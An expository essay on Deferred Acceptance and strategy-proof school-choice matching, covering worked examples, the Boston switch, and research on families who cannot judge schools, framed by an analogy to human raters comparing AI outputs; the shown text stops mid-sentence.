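# Strategy-proof matching and human preference comparisons when people cannot evaluate the options they rank

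## What is Deferred Acceptance, and why is truthful ranking safe under it?

Many school districts let families rank the public schools they want for a child, then use a fixed procedure, called a *matching mechanism*, to assign places based on those rankings. Companies that build AI systems also collect comparisons. A *rater* reads two answers from a language model and marks the better one, and the company trains on many such marks, usually through a reward model that learns to predict which answer raters prefer. Both families and raters may be unable to tell which option is better. A family may never have visited most of the schools on the form, and a rater may have to choose between two proofs, or two pieces of medical advice, without the training to check either. For school choice, economists have mechanisms under which no family can gain by misstating its ranking. The most widely used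 is Deferred Acceptance, in which students apply to schools in the order they ranked them and schools hold applicants only tentatively until the procedure ends.

Deferred Acceptance is usually said to make truthful ranking safe, but "truthful" could mean sincere or accurate. A *sincere* report states which option the person currently believes is better. An *accurate* report matches the ranking the person would give if fully informed. A *strategic* report departs from the person's beliefs about the options in order to change the outcome. Suppose a father hears from neighbours that the hill school is the best one nearby, and he ranks it first. His report is sincere. If a term inside each school would have convinced him that the river school suits his daughter better, his report is also inaccurate. If he still believes the hill school is better but ranks the river school first because the hill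 school always fills up, his report is strategic, though it happens to be accurate.

Deferred Acceptance removes the reason to rank strategically, but it does not make a sincere ranking accurate. Most of the theory does not need to distinguish sincerity from accuracy, because it assumes that each student is "perfectly informed about her own ordinal preference relation", as Kloosterman and Troyan (2020) describe the standard approach in *School choice with asymmetric information*. Under this assumption, economists call the sincere report "truth-telling". Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, prefer "straightforward", on the grounds that a family that reports something else is not being dishonest.

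### The procedure

Deferred Acceptance predates its use in schools. *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 2013; first published in 1962) describes two problems with American college admissions. Colleges had to guess how many applicants would accept their offers, and applicants might reasonably fear that telling a college it was their third choice would hurt their chances there. Gale and Shapley proposed that applicants apply in order of preference while colleges put off any final acceptance.

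In a school district, *priorities* take the place of a college's preferences. Each school admits applicants in a set order, which usually depends on things like siblings at the school, distance from home and a lottery number. The steps are as follows.

1. Every student applies to the first school on her list.
2. Each school tentatively holds its highest-priority applicants, up to the number of seats it has, and rejects the rest.
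3. Every rejected student applies to the next school on her list. Each school pools the new applicants with the ones it already holds, keeps those with the highest priority, and rejects the others, including students it was holding a moment ago.
4. Step 3 repeats until no school rejects anyone, or until the rejected students have run out of schools to try. Only then do the tentative places become final.

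No student applies to the same school twice, so the process has to stop.

Three students, Ana, Ben and Cal, apply to three schools, A, B and C, with one seat each. Ana ranks the schools A, B, C. Ben ranks them A, C, B. Cal ranks them B, A, C. School A's priority order is Cal, Ben, Ana, and school B's is Ana, Cal, Ben. School C's order does not matter here because only one student applies there.

| Round | Applications | A holds | B holds | C holds | Who must move on |
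| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana and Ben to A, Cal to B | Ben | Cal | nobody | Ana |
| 2 | Ana to B | Ben | Ana | nobody | Cal |
| 3 | Cal to A | Cal | Ana | nobody | Ben |
| 4 | Ben to C | Cal | Ana | Ben | nobody |

Cal ends at A, Ana at B and Ben at C. Ben held the seat at A for two rounds, then lost it to Cal, who applied later but had higher priority. Ana lost nothing by trying A first, because her priority at B still counted even though Cal was already there when she applied.

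Under the older procedure, Immediate Acceptance, every acceptance is instead final in the round it is made. Boston used it until 2005, so economists also call it the Boston mechanism. *School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) describes variants in Minneapolis, Seattle and Lee County, Florida. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and fills its seats from them by priority. In the second round, it offers any remaining seats to students who ranked it second, and so on.

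With the same three lists, Immediate Acceptance gives Ana her last choice. In round one, Ana and Ben both ask for A, and Cal asks for B. Ben gets A and Cal gets B, and both placements are final. Ana has top priority at B, her second choice, but it is now full, so she ends up at C. Had she ranked B first, she would have beaten Cal to it in round one. Cal would then have gone to C, despite having top priority at A, because A was also full. So under Immediate Acceptance, Ana can get B, the school Deferred Acceptance gives her, only if she hides that she prefers A.

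### What "strategy-proof" means

A mechanism is *strategy-proof* when no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. To put it formally, let *P* be a student's true ranking, *P′* any other ranking she could hand in, and *Q* the lists of everybody else. Write *f*(*P*, *Q*) for the school the mechanism *f* gives her. Then *f* is strategy-proof if, for every student and for every possible *P*, *P′* and *Q*,

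*f*(*P*, *Q*) ≽ *f*(*P′*, *Q*),

where ≽ means "at least as good, judged by *P*".

This guarantee is useful mainly because it holds for every *Q*. Ana does not have to forecast which schools will be popular, know her rivals' priorities, or assume that Ben and Cal are being sincere. Game theorists call reporting *P* a *dominant strategy*. The definition takes *P* as given, so it does not cover cases where other families have information about a school's worth to Ana (interdependent values).

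*Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (Dubins and Freedman, 1981) and *The Economics of Matching* (Roth, 1982) independently proved that Deferred Acceptance has this property for the students. Roth later conceded in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) that the original proofs were difficult. There is a shorter way to see why the property holds.

### The menu

Ana's *menu* is the set of schools she could get by submitting one list or another while everyone else's reports stay fixed. With three schools she has six possible lists, so it is quick to try them all.

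| Ana's list | Deferred Acceptance gives her | Immediate Acceptance gives her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C (her true ranking) | B | C |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | B | B |
| B, C, A | B | B |
| C, A, B | C | C |
| C, B, A | C | C |

Her menu is B and C, because she cannot get into school A however she ranks the schools. Under Deferred Acceptance she gets B if she ranks B above C, no matter where she puts A.

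A mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each student the school on her menu that is highest on her list. Gonczarowski and colleagues take this general claim from a 1979 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Ana's menu contains every school that some list would get her, given what the others report, so she cannot enlarge it by changing her own list. If the mechanism gives her the school on the menu that is highest on her list, then ranking truthfully gets her the best school that any list could. Conversely, if a mechanism is strategy-proof, no list gets Ana a better school than her true list does, so her true list must already get her the best school on the menu.

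Ana's menu under Immediate Acceptance is also B and C, and she cannot enlarge it under either mechanism. But Immediate Acceptance, unlike Deferred Acceptance, does not give her the school on the menu that she ranked highest. To get it, she has to work out beforehand which schools are on the menu and rank accordingly.

The hard step that remains is to show that Deferred Acceptance chooses from the menu by the student's own list. Dubins and Freedman imagined a student, Machiavelli, who waits to apply until all the others have settled. Waiting does not change the final assignment, which is the same whatever order students apply in. If Ana waits, she finds Ben at A, Cal at B, and C empty. She tries A, but Ben outranks her there. She then applies to B and displaces Cal, who moves to A and displaces Ben, who moves to C. The process stops because the last empty school now has an applicant. Ana's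 application to B dislodges Ben from A, but it cannot get her into A because Cal outranks her there too.

Their proof for the general case rests on a lemma about extra applications. If a student applies to a larger set of schools, every application and rejection that the smaller set would have set off still happens eventually. Suppose an honest list leaves Ana with her third choice, but some false list would have won her a school X that she likes better. Remove from the false list every school she likes less than X. By the lemma, she still gets X, because any rejection by X under the shorter list would also have happened under the longer one. The shortened list contains only schools that rejected her when she was honest. The run with the shortened list ended when some student applied to the last empty school, leaving Ana at X. By the lemma, that application must also have happened in the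 honest run, before her second choice could reject her. It would have ended the process, so she would never have received that rejection. But she did receive it, so no such false list exists. Dubins and Freedman wrote the proof for schools with one seat each, but students are also protected when schools have many seats.

The usual description of Deferred Acceptance doesn't show a student's menu, and Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, no slight change to that description could. They found a separate method for working out the menu, which leaves the student out and has schools make offers to the remaining students. Without Ana, schools A and B both make an offer to Cal, who keeps B. A then makes an offer to Ben, and C is left with nobody. Ana's menu consists of the schools where she outranks the student in this imaginary assignment, along with any that still have a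 free seat. She outranks Cal at B, and C is free, but Ben outranks her at A, so her menu is again B and C.

### Stability and its price

Strategy-proofness alone is easy to achieve. A district could order students by lottery and let each in turn choose her favourite of the remaining schools, and no student would have a reason to misreport her preferences. Colleges often assign dormitory rooms this way. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez point out that a school district usually cannot, because state and local rules give a child different priorities at different schools, and a single lottery order ignores those priorities.

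Deferred Acceptance respects those priorities by producing a stable assignment. Gale and Shapley called an assignment *unstable* if some student prefers another college to her own and that college prefers her to someone it has admitted, because the two could then abandon the assignment and match with each other. In Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez's translation to schools, *stability* means that no student has justified envy, so no student loses a seat she wanted to someone with lower priority at that school. Suppose Ana prefers school A to the school she ends up with. She must have already applied to A and been rejected in favor of students with higher priority. A replaces those students only with others who have even higher priority, so it never gives a seat to someone ranked below Ana.

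Gale and Shapley also proved that every student does at least as well under Deferred Acceptance as under any other stable assignment. A school is *possible* for a student if some stable assignment sends her there. They showed step by step that no school ever rejects a student for whom it is possible.

Even the best stable assignment can be improved for some students without making any other student worse off. Ana is at B and Cal is at A, but each prefers the other's school. If they swapped, both would get their first choice and Ben would stay where he is. The swap would be unstable, though, because Ben also prefers A to his own school and has higher priority there than Ana. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez used an almost identical example, which they credit to Roth, to show that eliminating justified envy can conflict with efficiency. Their alternative, *top trading cycles*, is also strategy-proof.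 It in effect lets students trade their priorities, and it would make this swap. Whether a district should prefer deferred acceptance or top trading cycles depends on whether it regards a priority as an entitlement or merely as a way of rationing seats, and mathematics probably can't settle that.

### Where the protection stops

The guarantee covers only the side that applies. Suppose two students, Dee and Eli, apply to two colleges, X and Y, with one place each. Dee prefers X and Eli prefers Y, but X prefers Eli and Y prefers Dee. Both students get their first choice in round one, and each college gets its second. But if X declares Dee unacceptable, she applies to Y, Y drops Eli for her, and Eli goes to X, so X gains by misreporting. If the colleges make the offers instead, the students can gain by misreporting. These two assignments are the only stable ones, so every stable mechanism must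 pick one of them and leave somebody with a reason to misreport. Roth's impossibility theorem states that no stable mechanism makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for both sides. When colleges have several places, no stable mechanism makes truthful reporting safe for all of them, even if they make the offers.

This limit matters little in a district like Boston, because the central administration sets the priorities and schools have no lists of their own to falsify. It matters more in New York City, where high schools take an active part in admissions.

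The definition also covers only one student acting alone. If Ben ranks C first, Ana gets A and Cal gets B, while Ben still gets C, so he helps two others without doing worse himself. Dubins and Freedman proved that a group of students who misreport together cannot *all* end up strictly better off. They had hoped to prove that if one of them gained, another would have to lose, but David Gale showed them a counterexample much like Ben's. This gap seems small in a district where nobody can pay Ben for the favour.

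Limits on the length of the list weaken the guarantee more. The menu argument assumes that Ana can rank every school she might want, so that her favourite on the menu is sure to be on her list. If the district let her name only one school and she sincerely wrote A, she would get no place. She would have to guess what was on her menu and write B, which is the kind of guesswork the mechanism was meant to remove. Gimbert, Mathieu and Mauras (2021), in *Constrained school choice with incomplete information*, note that such caps are the norm in large systems, and give as an example the French university admissions platform Parcoursup, where more than 900,000 applicants each had to choose a shortlist of 20. Part of the guarantee still holds under a cap, because once a student has chosen *which* schools to list, she can do no better than to list them in her true order.

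### Why a district would want it

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez recommended strategy-proof mechanisms partly because they relieve parents of "devising complicated admissions strategies". Their paper led to a Boston Globe article on how hard it was to choose a good strategy under the city's system, and then to meetings with the school district. Two papers by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, *The Boston Public School Match* and *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), recount these events. District staff wanted evidence that families were gaming the system, and shared their records.

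Some families clearly understood how to rank strategically. The district's guide advised parents who wanted a better chance at their first choice to consider less popular schools. A parent group in the west of the city told its members to rank either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular one first and a safe one second. In the records for 2001–02, 151 kindergarten applicants ranked the Lyndon school first and only 45 ranked it second. Ranking it second was worthless, because first-choice applicants had already filled it. Tastes could also explain such a drop, but the Lyndon was an outlier among the schools in its zone.

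Other families seem not to have known. At Young Achievers, a citywide school with 38 kindergarten seats, 132 applicants ranked it first and another 79 ranked it second, with no chance of getting in. The 2006 paper focuses on children who got none of the schools on their list, because the district usually sent them to the nearest school with room, and these schools had lower average test scores than the ones the families had asked for. There were 202 such children at kindergarten level, and the economists could test 159 of their cases. Of those 159 children, 64% would have got a school on their list if their family had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top.

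That figure overstates how much good advice could have helped everyone at once, because each extra child who gets a seat takes it from another child. This is also central to the fairness argument, because under Immediate Acceptance a family that understands the rules gains at the expense of one that doesn't. A strategy-proof mechanism removes that advantage. It is less clear how closely the advantage followed income. Among the children who went unassigned after their families ranked oversubscribed schools first and second, and who then stayed in the public system, the share with subsidised lunches was only slightly above average.

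The economists also checked what would happen if families were slow to change how they ranked schools. They ran Deferred Acceptance on the old lists, strategic or not, and 73.7% of kindergarten applicants got the school they had ranked first, compared with 77.9% under the existing rules. About the same number got one of their top three. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously to switch to Deferred Acceptance.

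## What must a family know for the guarantee to hold?

After the 2005 switch, Boston's families could rank schools in their true order of preference without studying one another's plans, but they still needed to have such an order. Matching theory assumes that they do, and often assumes more. Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information*, describe the usual assumption as complete information, meaning that every participant knows everyone else's preferences as well as her own.

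Deferred Acceptance protects families even when they are not fully informed. A family does not need to know what other families want. It can even be unsure which school would be better for its own child, as long as other families have no information on that question. If they do have some, the protection can fail.

### Not knowing what other families want

Under a strategy-proof mechanism, an honest list is a family's best choice whatever the other families report, so the family does not need to know their lists. Because an honest list is best in every case, it is also best on average, whatever probabilities the family assigns to those cases.

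In *Two-sided matching with incomplete information about others' preferences*, Roth (1989) studied matching in which participants know their own preferences but are uncertain about each other's. The side that makes the applications can still safely rank its options truthfully, but the side that receives them cannot.

Fernandez and colleagues give an example in which three firms make offers to three workers, who don't know which of two rankings one of the firms holds. The same assignment is the only stable one under both rankings. Yet in one equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone), two workers leave an acceptable firm off their lists, and every worker does better on average than in the stable assignment. In school choice, this matters mainly where some schools rank applicants themselves, as in New York.

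### Being unsure which school is better

Suppose a student doesn't know her own ranking because she can't tell whether School A would suit her very well or not at all. Economists say that students have *private values* when nothing other people know about a school would help a student judge its worth to her. A plausible example is whether she will enjoy a school's music programme.

With private values she should rank the schools by expected value, and the menu argument shows why. Write *v*(*s*) for what school *s* will turn out to be worth to her, and *M* for her menu, from which Deferred Acceptance gives her the school that stands highest on her list. The menu depends on other people's reports and on priorities. Under private values neither says anything about *v*, so for every school

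E[*v*(*s*) | *M*] = E[*v*(*s*)].

The school with the highest expected value on the menu is therefore the same whether or not she knows what the menu is. If she ranks by expected value, she gets that school from every possible menu. No other list can do better, given what she knows. (The values should already reflect how much the family dislikes risk.)

Suppose school A is worth 1 to a student with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and school B is worth 0.5 to her for certain. Each school has one seat. The only other student has priority at A, and she has priority at B. Suppose first that A also suits him with probability 0.6, independently of whether it suits her, and that he knows his own taste. If she ranks A first, then with probability 0.6 he takes A and she gets B. With probability 0.4 he prefers B and she gets A, which is still worth 0.6 to her on average. Her expected value is 0.6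 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.5 if she ranks B first.

Her list is sincere, because she believes A is the better bet, but it is inaccurate 40% of the time. Strategy-proofness does not correct this inaccuracy, which can affect a whole district at once. *Assignment mechanisms* (2021) models a school's value to an applicant as the sum of a part common to everyone and a personal part that takes effort to learn. Applicants who haven't learned the personal part can rank schools only by the common part, so their sincere lists all look alike. The mechanism then cannot match each child to the school that suits that child.

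Other students' knowledge can still affect which school a student gets. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) models students choosing in order of priority between school A, which has limited room, and school B, which has room for everybody. An uninformed student takes A whenever it is available, while an informed student takes it only if she has learned that B suits her badly. So as more of the students ahead of her learn about B, a student's chance of a place at A goes up or stays the same. But she can infer from a free place only that B suited some of them, and with private values that is no reason to think less of A.

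Chen and He (2022) make a related point in *Information acquisition and provision in school choice*. In their private-values model, a student would learn about others' preferences only to compete with them.

### When other families know something about the school

Parents also care about qualities such as how good the teaching is, and what one family knows about these is relevant to another. Economists call this *interdependent values*. In an example with the same two students, schools, priorities and numbers, A is now a good school (worth 1 to either student) with probability 0.6 and a bad one (worth 0 to either) otherwise. The other student knows which it is, but she doesn't.

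| Her list | If A is good (probability 0.6) | If A is bad (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first | He takes A, she gets B, worth 0.5 | He prefers B, she gets A, worth 0 | 0.3 |
| B first | She gets B, worth 0.5 | She gets B, worth 0.5 | 0.5 |

School A still has the higher expected value, 0.6 against 0.5, but ranking it first now lowers her expected payoff by 0.2. The change from the private case comes entirely from the 40% of cases where she gets A. A is on her menu only when he has turned it down, which he does only when it is bad, so in those cases it is now worth nothing to her instead of 0.6 on average.

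The list that puts B first is hard to classify. She believes that A is probably the better school, so by the definition used here the list is strategic. She could reply that she is reporting which school she would rather have *when she can have it*. Either way, she had to predict what the other student would do, and Deferred Acceptance was supposed to spare families that sort of forecasting. If he ignored his information and always ranked B first, she would get A whether it was good or bad, and ranking A first would give her 0.6. So her best list depends on how he ranks the schools.

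Kloosterman and Troyan call the underlying problem the *curse of acceptance*. Less informed students tend to get places at schools that better informed students chose not to attend, so a student should think less of a school once she learns that she got in. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions, where winning is a sign that the other bidders thought the object was worth less.

### How badly an uninformed student can do

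In Kloosterman and Troyan's model, a random *state of the world* determines how much each student would value each school. Informed students then learn their own ranking, while uninformed students learn nothing. Everyone submits a list, and the district runs Deferred Acceptance. In the simplest version, all students share one ranking of the schools, and every possible ranking is equally likely. An uninformed student therefore starts with no reason to prefer any school.

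No mechanism can be strategy-proof in the usual sense when some students are uninformed, because a student can't base her list on a ranking she doesn't know. With private values, her ranking by expected value is a good substitute. If values are interdependent, however, there is generally no list that is best whatever the other students do. An honest list is still a dominant strategy for informed students.

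Their main example has four schools with one seat each. Call the informed students Fay, Gil and Hal, and the uninformed one Ida.

| School | Priority order, highest first |
| --- | --- |
| A | Fay, Gil, Hal, Ida |
| B | Fay, Hal, Gil, Ida |
| C | Hal, Fay, Ida, Gil |
| D | Gil, Fay, Ida, Hal |

Deferred Acceptance gives the same final result if Ida is added last, so we can run it without her first. The three informed students then take the three best schools and leave the worst one empty. Ida can avoid the worst school only by displacing somebody, and she outranks only Gil at C and Hal at D. Of the 24 possible quality orders, Gil ends up at C only when the order is A-B-C-D, and Hal ends up at D only when it is B-A-D-C.

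In both cases Ida's menu is C and D. In the first, C is the third-best school and D is the worst, and in the second the reverse is true. Her list ranks C and D in the same order in both cases, so it is right in one and wrong in the other. Whatever she writes, she gets the worst school in 23 of the 24 cases and the third best in one.

That figure overstates how much Ida's own ignorance hurts her. If she were informed too, she would choose correctly in both cases but would still get the worst school in 22 of 24. Kloosterman and Troyan acknowledge that her low priority is part of the reason. The other students' knowledge matters much more. If none of the four knew anything, their lists would be the same in every state, so Ida would always get the same school, which would be the worst one in only 6 of 24 cases.

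All of Ida's lists are equally good in that example, which is unusual. Kloosterman and Troyan give another set of priorities under which her choice of list matters.

| School | Priority order, highest first |
| --- | --- |
| A | Hal, Ida, Gil, Fay |
| B | Gil, Fay, Ida, Hal |
| C | Gil, Fay, Hal, Ida |
| D | Gil, Fay, Hal, Ida |

Kloosterman and Troyan then swap Fay and Hal at school D, change nothing else, and report that this reverses Ida's best strategy. She should rank B above A before the swap and A above B after it. Fay and Hal both outrank her at D in either case, and she never gets into D unless it is the worst school.

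Checking all 24 quality orders with these priorities gives a milder result. Before the swap, Ida can avoid the worst school only when the order is C, D, B, A or D, C, B, A. In both cases Hal ends up at B, where she outranks him, so she needs to rank B above A. After the swap, she has a chance in three orders, but no single list succeeds in all three, because two of them leave Fay at A, where Ida outranks her, and the third leaves Hal at B.

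| Ida's list | Cases in which she avoids the worst school, before the swap | After the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 2 |
| B, C, A, D | 2 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 2 |

One list is best both times, so "reverses" is too strong. Their broader conclusion still holds. The swap didn't change Ida's own priorities, yet the list A, B, C, D, which follows them, goes from useless to as good as any. She can't tell which lists are good without knowing the other students' priorities, and even if the district published those, few parents could do this calculation.

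### Students who want to move afterwards

The usual definition of a stable assignment doesn't fit a student who doesn't know which schools she prefers. In Kloosterman and Troyan's version, an assignment is stable if no student can gain on average by asking to move to another school, counting only the cases where that school would accept her. She makes this comparison knowing which school she got and how the assignment depends on the state of the world.

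In the first example, suppose Ida ranked C above D and got C. This happens in the six cases where C is the worst school and the one where it is third best. School D would take her only if Hal were there, which means the quality order is B, A, D, C and D is better than C. If D refuses, she keeps her place at C, so she can only gain by asking D, and the assignment isn't stable. The same reasoning applies with C and D exchanged if she ranked D higher, so no equilibrium of Deferred Acceptance is stable in this example.

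Kloosterman and Troyan cite appeals in New York City as a sign that instability is a practical concern. In 2004, more than 5,000 students there appealed against the places that Deferred Acceptance had given them, including about 300 who had received their stated first choice.

The figures come from *The New York City High School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, three economists who helped to design the system. More than 90,000 students had submitted lists, just over 5,100 appealed, and the city granted around 2,600 of the appeals. The 300 students who appealed after getting their first choice would have had no reason to do so if they had known their own rankings and reported them honestly. The economists suggest that some of these families had bad information about new programmes, and that other appeals reflect the difficulty of eliciting preferences from applicants aged 13 or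 14.

Neither explanation requires a curse of acceptance. A family can find out more about a school after getting in, which would happen with private values too. The other 4,800 appeals are even weaker evidence, because New York capped lists at 12 schools, more than 22,000 students filled all 12 places, and a separate round for the specialised schools could produce unstable assignments. The appeals suggest that some sincere lists were inaccurate, but they don't show how often this was because other families knew more.

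### Pooling what people know

If informed students know which schools are good, the district might be able to learn this from their lists and use it on everyone's behalf. Kloosterman and Troyan's *state-learning mechanism* does this. The district announces an arbitrary ranking in advance. Uninformed students submit that ranking to signal that they don't know, and informed students submit the true one. If every list, with at most one exception, is either the announced ranking or one other ranking, the district treats that other ranking as everyone's true preference and computes a stable assignment from it. Otherwise it uses a fixed assignment. The mechanism works when at least three students are informed, and nobody can gain by deviating alone because the district ignores a single odd list.

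The flaw is that the district overrides what some students wrote. Suppose the quality order is A, B, C, D and Ida's list puts D above C. Stability requires the district to send her to C anyway and Gil to D, on the assumption that she doesn't know her own preferences. If she really does prefer D, she and Gil would both like to swap, and neither Fay nor Hal would have grounds to object. Kloosterman and Troyan prove that, for some priorities, any mechanism that is stable and has an equilibrium in which informed students report honestly will produce this kind of waste if all the students turn out to be informed. A district would need to be very sure how families' preferences are related before it relied on such a mechanism, and it is hard to see how it could be that sure.

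Pooling information can also give those who have it a reason to lie. Chakraborty, Citanna and Ostrovsky (2010), in *Two-sided matching with interdependent values*, had already studied a market in which the colleges are uncertain about the applicants. Each college has partial information and would learn something from the others, much as a law school becomes more interested in a candidate who has offers elsewhere. In one of their examples, a college wants a student who prefers a rival college. It also knows whether a second student would be a good match for the rival, which the rival can't tell. By misreporting this, it can steer the rival towards the second student and get the first for itself. No stable mechanism exists in that example.

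A stable mechanism exists if all students rank the colleges in the same order and each college sees only its own admissions. The colleges then choose in that order, each using its own information and the earlier choices. If colleges can see the whole assignment, stability may still fail, because a college can learn from the admissions of a lower-ranked college and try to take a student from it.

*Crowdsourcing and optimal market design* (Pakzad-Hurson, 2018) proposes using penalties to encourage honest reports. Participants first report what they have observed about the quality of each option. The designer combines the reports into one assessment per option and runs an ordinary mechanism as if the assessments were correct. Participants then pay a fixed penalty for each report that disagrees with the combined assessment. As the market grows, the probability of reaching the fully informed outcome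 approaches one exponentially fast, and the total penalty shrinks towards zero, provided that the number of participants grows faster than the logarithm of the number of options.

A person with only weak evidence might avoid the penalty by repeating what everybody already believes. To address this, Pakzad-Hurson would allow only coarse reports, as a film site might ask reviewers for a thumbs up or down. The method also assumes independent observations, which is a bigger worry for schools. If most parents have heard the same false rumour, the majority view will be wrong and the penalties will fall on those who know better. The method could work without money by occasionally withholding what a participant would have received, but a district can't reasonably withhold a child's school place.

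### Secure schools

Kloosterman and Troyan's own remedy keeps Deferred Acceptance but changes the priorities. A *secure school* is one a student is certain to get if she ranks it first. Formally, school *s* is secure for student *j* if the number of students with priority at least as high as hers, counting herself, does not exceed its number of seats. In the two-school example, school B was secure for the uninformed student, so she could count on 0.5.

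If every student has a secure school, there is an equilibrium in which informed students report their true rankings and each uninformed student ranks a secure school first. An uninformed student then gets the same school in every state of the world. With four schools, that school is equally likely to be her best, second best, third best or worst. Kloosterman and Troyan prove that no other list gives her a better chance of getting one of her top k schools, for any k. The resulting assignment is also stable.

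The same reasoning applies in a larger model where students' tastes differ but better schools are more popular overall. Suppose two equally likely states are identical except that a student's secure school and the river school swap quality. If she ranks the river school first, she may get in only in the state where it is the worse school, because it is less popular there. In the other state, the river school is better and rejects her, so she gets her secure school and again ends up with the worse of the two.

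These results depend on strong conditions. Every student must have a secure school, and in the larger model each has exactly one. Lottery numbers settle the remaining priorities, and a student's priority is unrelated to how much she knows. The model also has no partly informed students, and an uninformed student must have no reason to think that one school is better than another.

That last condition matters a lot. Suppose that in the two-school example a coin toss now decides who has priority at A, and A is good with probability 0.8. B is still her secure school, worth 0.5. If she ranks A first and A is good, she gets A half the time and B the other half, for an average of 0.75. If A is bad, she gets it and it is worth nothing. Her expected value from ranking A first is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so she should rank A above her secure school. Most real families are probably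 in her position, with some idea of which schools are good but less than their neighbours have. Kloosterman and Troyan leave partly informed families to future research and expect clear results to be hard to get.

They also use the larger model to ask whether uninformed families gain from school choice. Without secure schools, uninformed students do worse under Deferred Acceptance than if the district had assigned every student to the school that would have been secure for her, because informed students take the better places. With secure schools, nobody is worse off than under that assignment and some students are better off, but only informed students gain, since the uninformed get the same school either way.

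Much then depends on how a district assigns the secure places. Kloosterman and Troyan warn against the obvious choice, the neighbourhood school, if less informed families tend to live near worse schools. They are more interested in a Boston scheme that sorted schools into quality tiers and let each family rank a few nearby schools from each tier. A high priority at a school should weaken the curse somewhat even if it doesn't guarantee a place.

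### Do families really hold information that others need?

The curse arises only if informed families recognise the better schools and fill them. *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets* presents what it describes as the first empirical evidence of interdependent values in a two-sided matching market, but the evidence concerns the admitting side, in this case medical programmes in Denmark. It comes from administrative records and an information experiment. Applicants and rival programmes both had information that a programme could have used to admit students who were more likely to stay. Programmes responded by favouring local applicants.

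Neal and Root (2023), in *The Provision of Information and Incentives in School Assignment Mechanisms*, review research on what parents seem to know. Parents in New York favour high schools that have enrolled high-achieving students in the past. Among schools with similar intakes, they show no tendency to favour the ones that do more to raise achievement. Either they can't tell which schools those are or they don't mind. An open seat in New York therefore suggests that a child's future classmates will be lower achieving, but it is only weak evidence of how effective the school is, given its intake.

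In Trinidad and Tobago, by contrast, parents' rankings seem to reflect how much schools improve test results and later outcomes such as arrests and employment. An uninformed family there has more reason to be wary of a school that other families have passed over.

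## Does Deferred Acceptance give families a reason to learn about schools?

The models so far treat each family's knowledge as fixed, but families also decide how much to learn about schools, and learning takes time. Chen and He give the example of New York City, whose high school directory had 600 pages and covered nearly 700 programmes. A family could visit a few schools or just copy a published ranking.

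Deferred Acceptance gives families a reason to learn which schools they prefer, but that reason gets weaker as their chance of admission falls, and it doesn't include the benefit their learning brings to other families. In several models, too few families learn as a result.

### What each mechanism rewards

In Chen and He's theoretical model, students have private values and at first know only how those values are distributed. A student can pay for a chance to learn her own ranking, and then pay again for a chance to learn her *intensity of preference*, which is how much better one school is than another. In a separate version, a student who already knows both can pay to learn other students' preferences. A lottery held after everyone has applied sets the priorities.

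| Information | Worth buying under Deferred Acceptance? | Worth buying under Immediate Acceptance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her own ranking | Always | Always |
| Her own intensity of preference | Never | Sometimes |
| Other students' preferences | Never | Sometimes |

Under Deferred Acceptance, a student who prefers A to B should rank A higher, however strong her preference and whatever other students want. She therefore has no reason to learn how much she prefers A or what others prefer. Under Immediate Acceptance, ranking A first can make her lose a place at B, so she has reason to learn how much she would mind losing B and how many others want A. Chen and He consider acquiring information about other students' preferences individually rational but socially wasteful, and they see its absence as an advantage of strategy-proof mechanisms. Their reasoning also applies to top trading cycles.

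The two "always" entries depend on the model's assumption that the first bit of effort yields information at an infinitely high rate, so every student makes some effort to learn. If even a first look at a school takes a day off work, some families might not look at all.

The claim that Deferred Acceptance never gives students a reason to learn other students' preferences depends on the lottery. A student who knows her priorities in advance can use those preferences to work out which schools would take her, and so which are worth a visit.

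Giving families a reason to learn about schools also doesn't guarantee that learning will help them overall. If all students have the same ranking, Deferred Acceptance gives them the same average welfare whether or not they know that ranking, because they all submit the same list and the lottery decides who goes where.

### What students paid for in the laboratory

Chen and He tested these predictions on University of Michigan students, with 72 in each of four treatments. Groups of three students competed for three schools with one seat each. School A was worth 100 points and school C nothing. School B was worth 110 points to a student with probability 1/5 and 10 points otherwise. Depending on the treatment, students could pay to learn either their own value for B or the other two students' values. Each student named the most she would pay, up to 15 points, and the computer drew a random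 price. If the price was below her limit, she paid that price and got the information, so she had no reason to misstate her limit.

Under Deferred Acceptance, a student gains very little from learning her own value for B. This information changes her list only if B is worth 110 to her, which happens one time in five. The new list changes her school only if she comes first in the lottery, which happens one time in three, and she then gains 10 points by getting B instead of A. So she should give up at most 1/5 × 1/3 × 10 = 0.67 points to learn her value. Under Immediate Acceptance, a student who ranks B first competes for it only with others who did the same, so knowing that B suits her is worth much more.

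| Information and mechanism | Predicted willingness to pay (points) | Average observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own value, Immediate Acceptance | 5.2 to 8 | 6.56 |
| Own value, Deferred Acceptance | 0.67 | 4.44 |
| Others' values, Immediate Acceptance | 0 to 0.24 | 4.51 |
| Others' values, Deferred Acceptance | 0 | 2.21 |

Students were willing to pay more for both kinds of information under Immediate Acceptance than under Deferred Acceptance, as the theory predicts. But in three of the four treatments they offered far more than the information was worth. Chen and He attribute 51–71% of the amounts to what they call conformity, because students who expected others to pay more offered more themselves. They acknowledge that the causation may run the other way, if people assume that others behave as they do. They attribute another 21–32% to curiosity, which they measured by how much a student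 would pay to learn the outcome of a lottery when she already knew her winnings.

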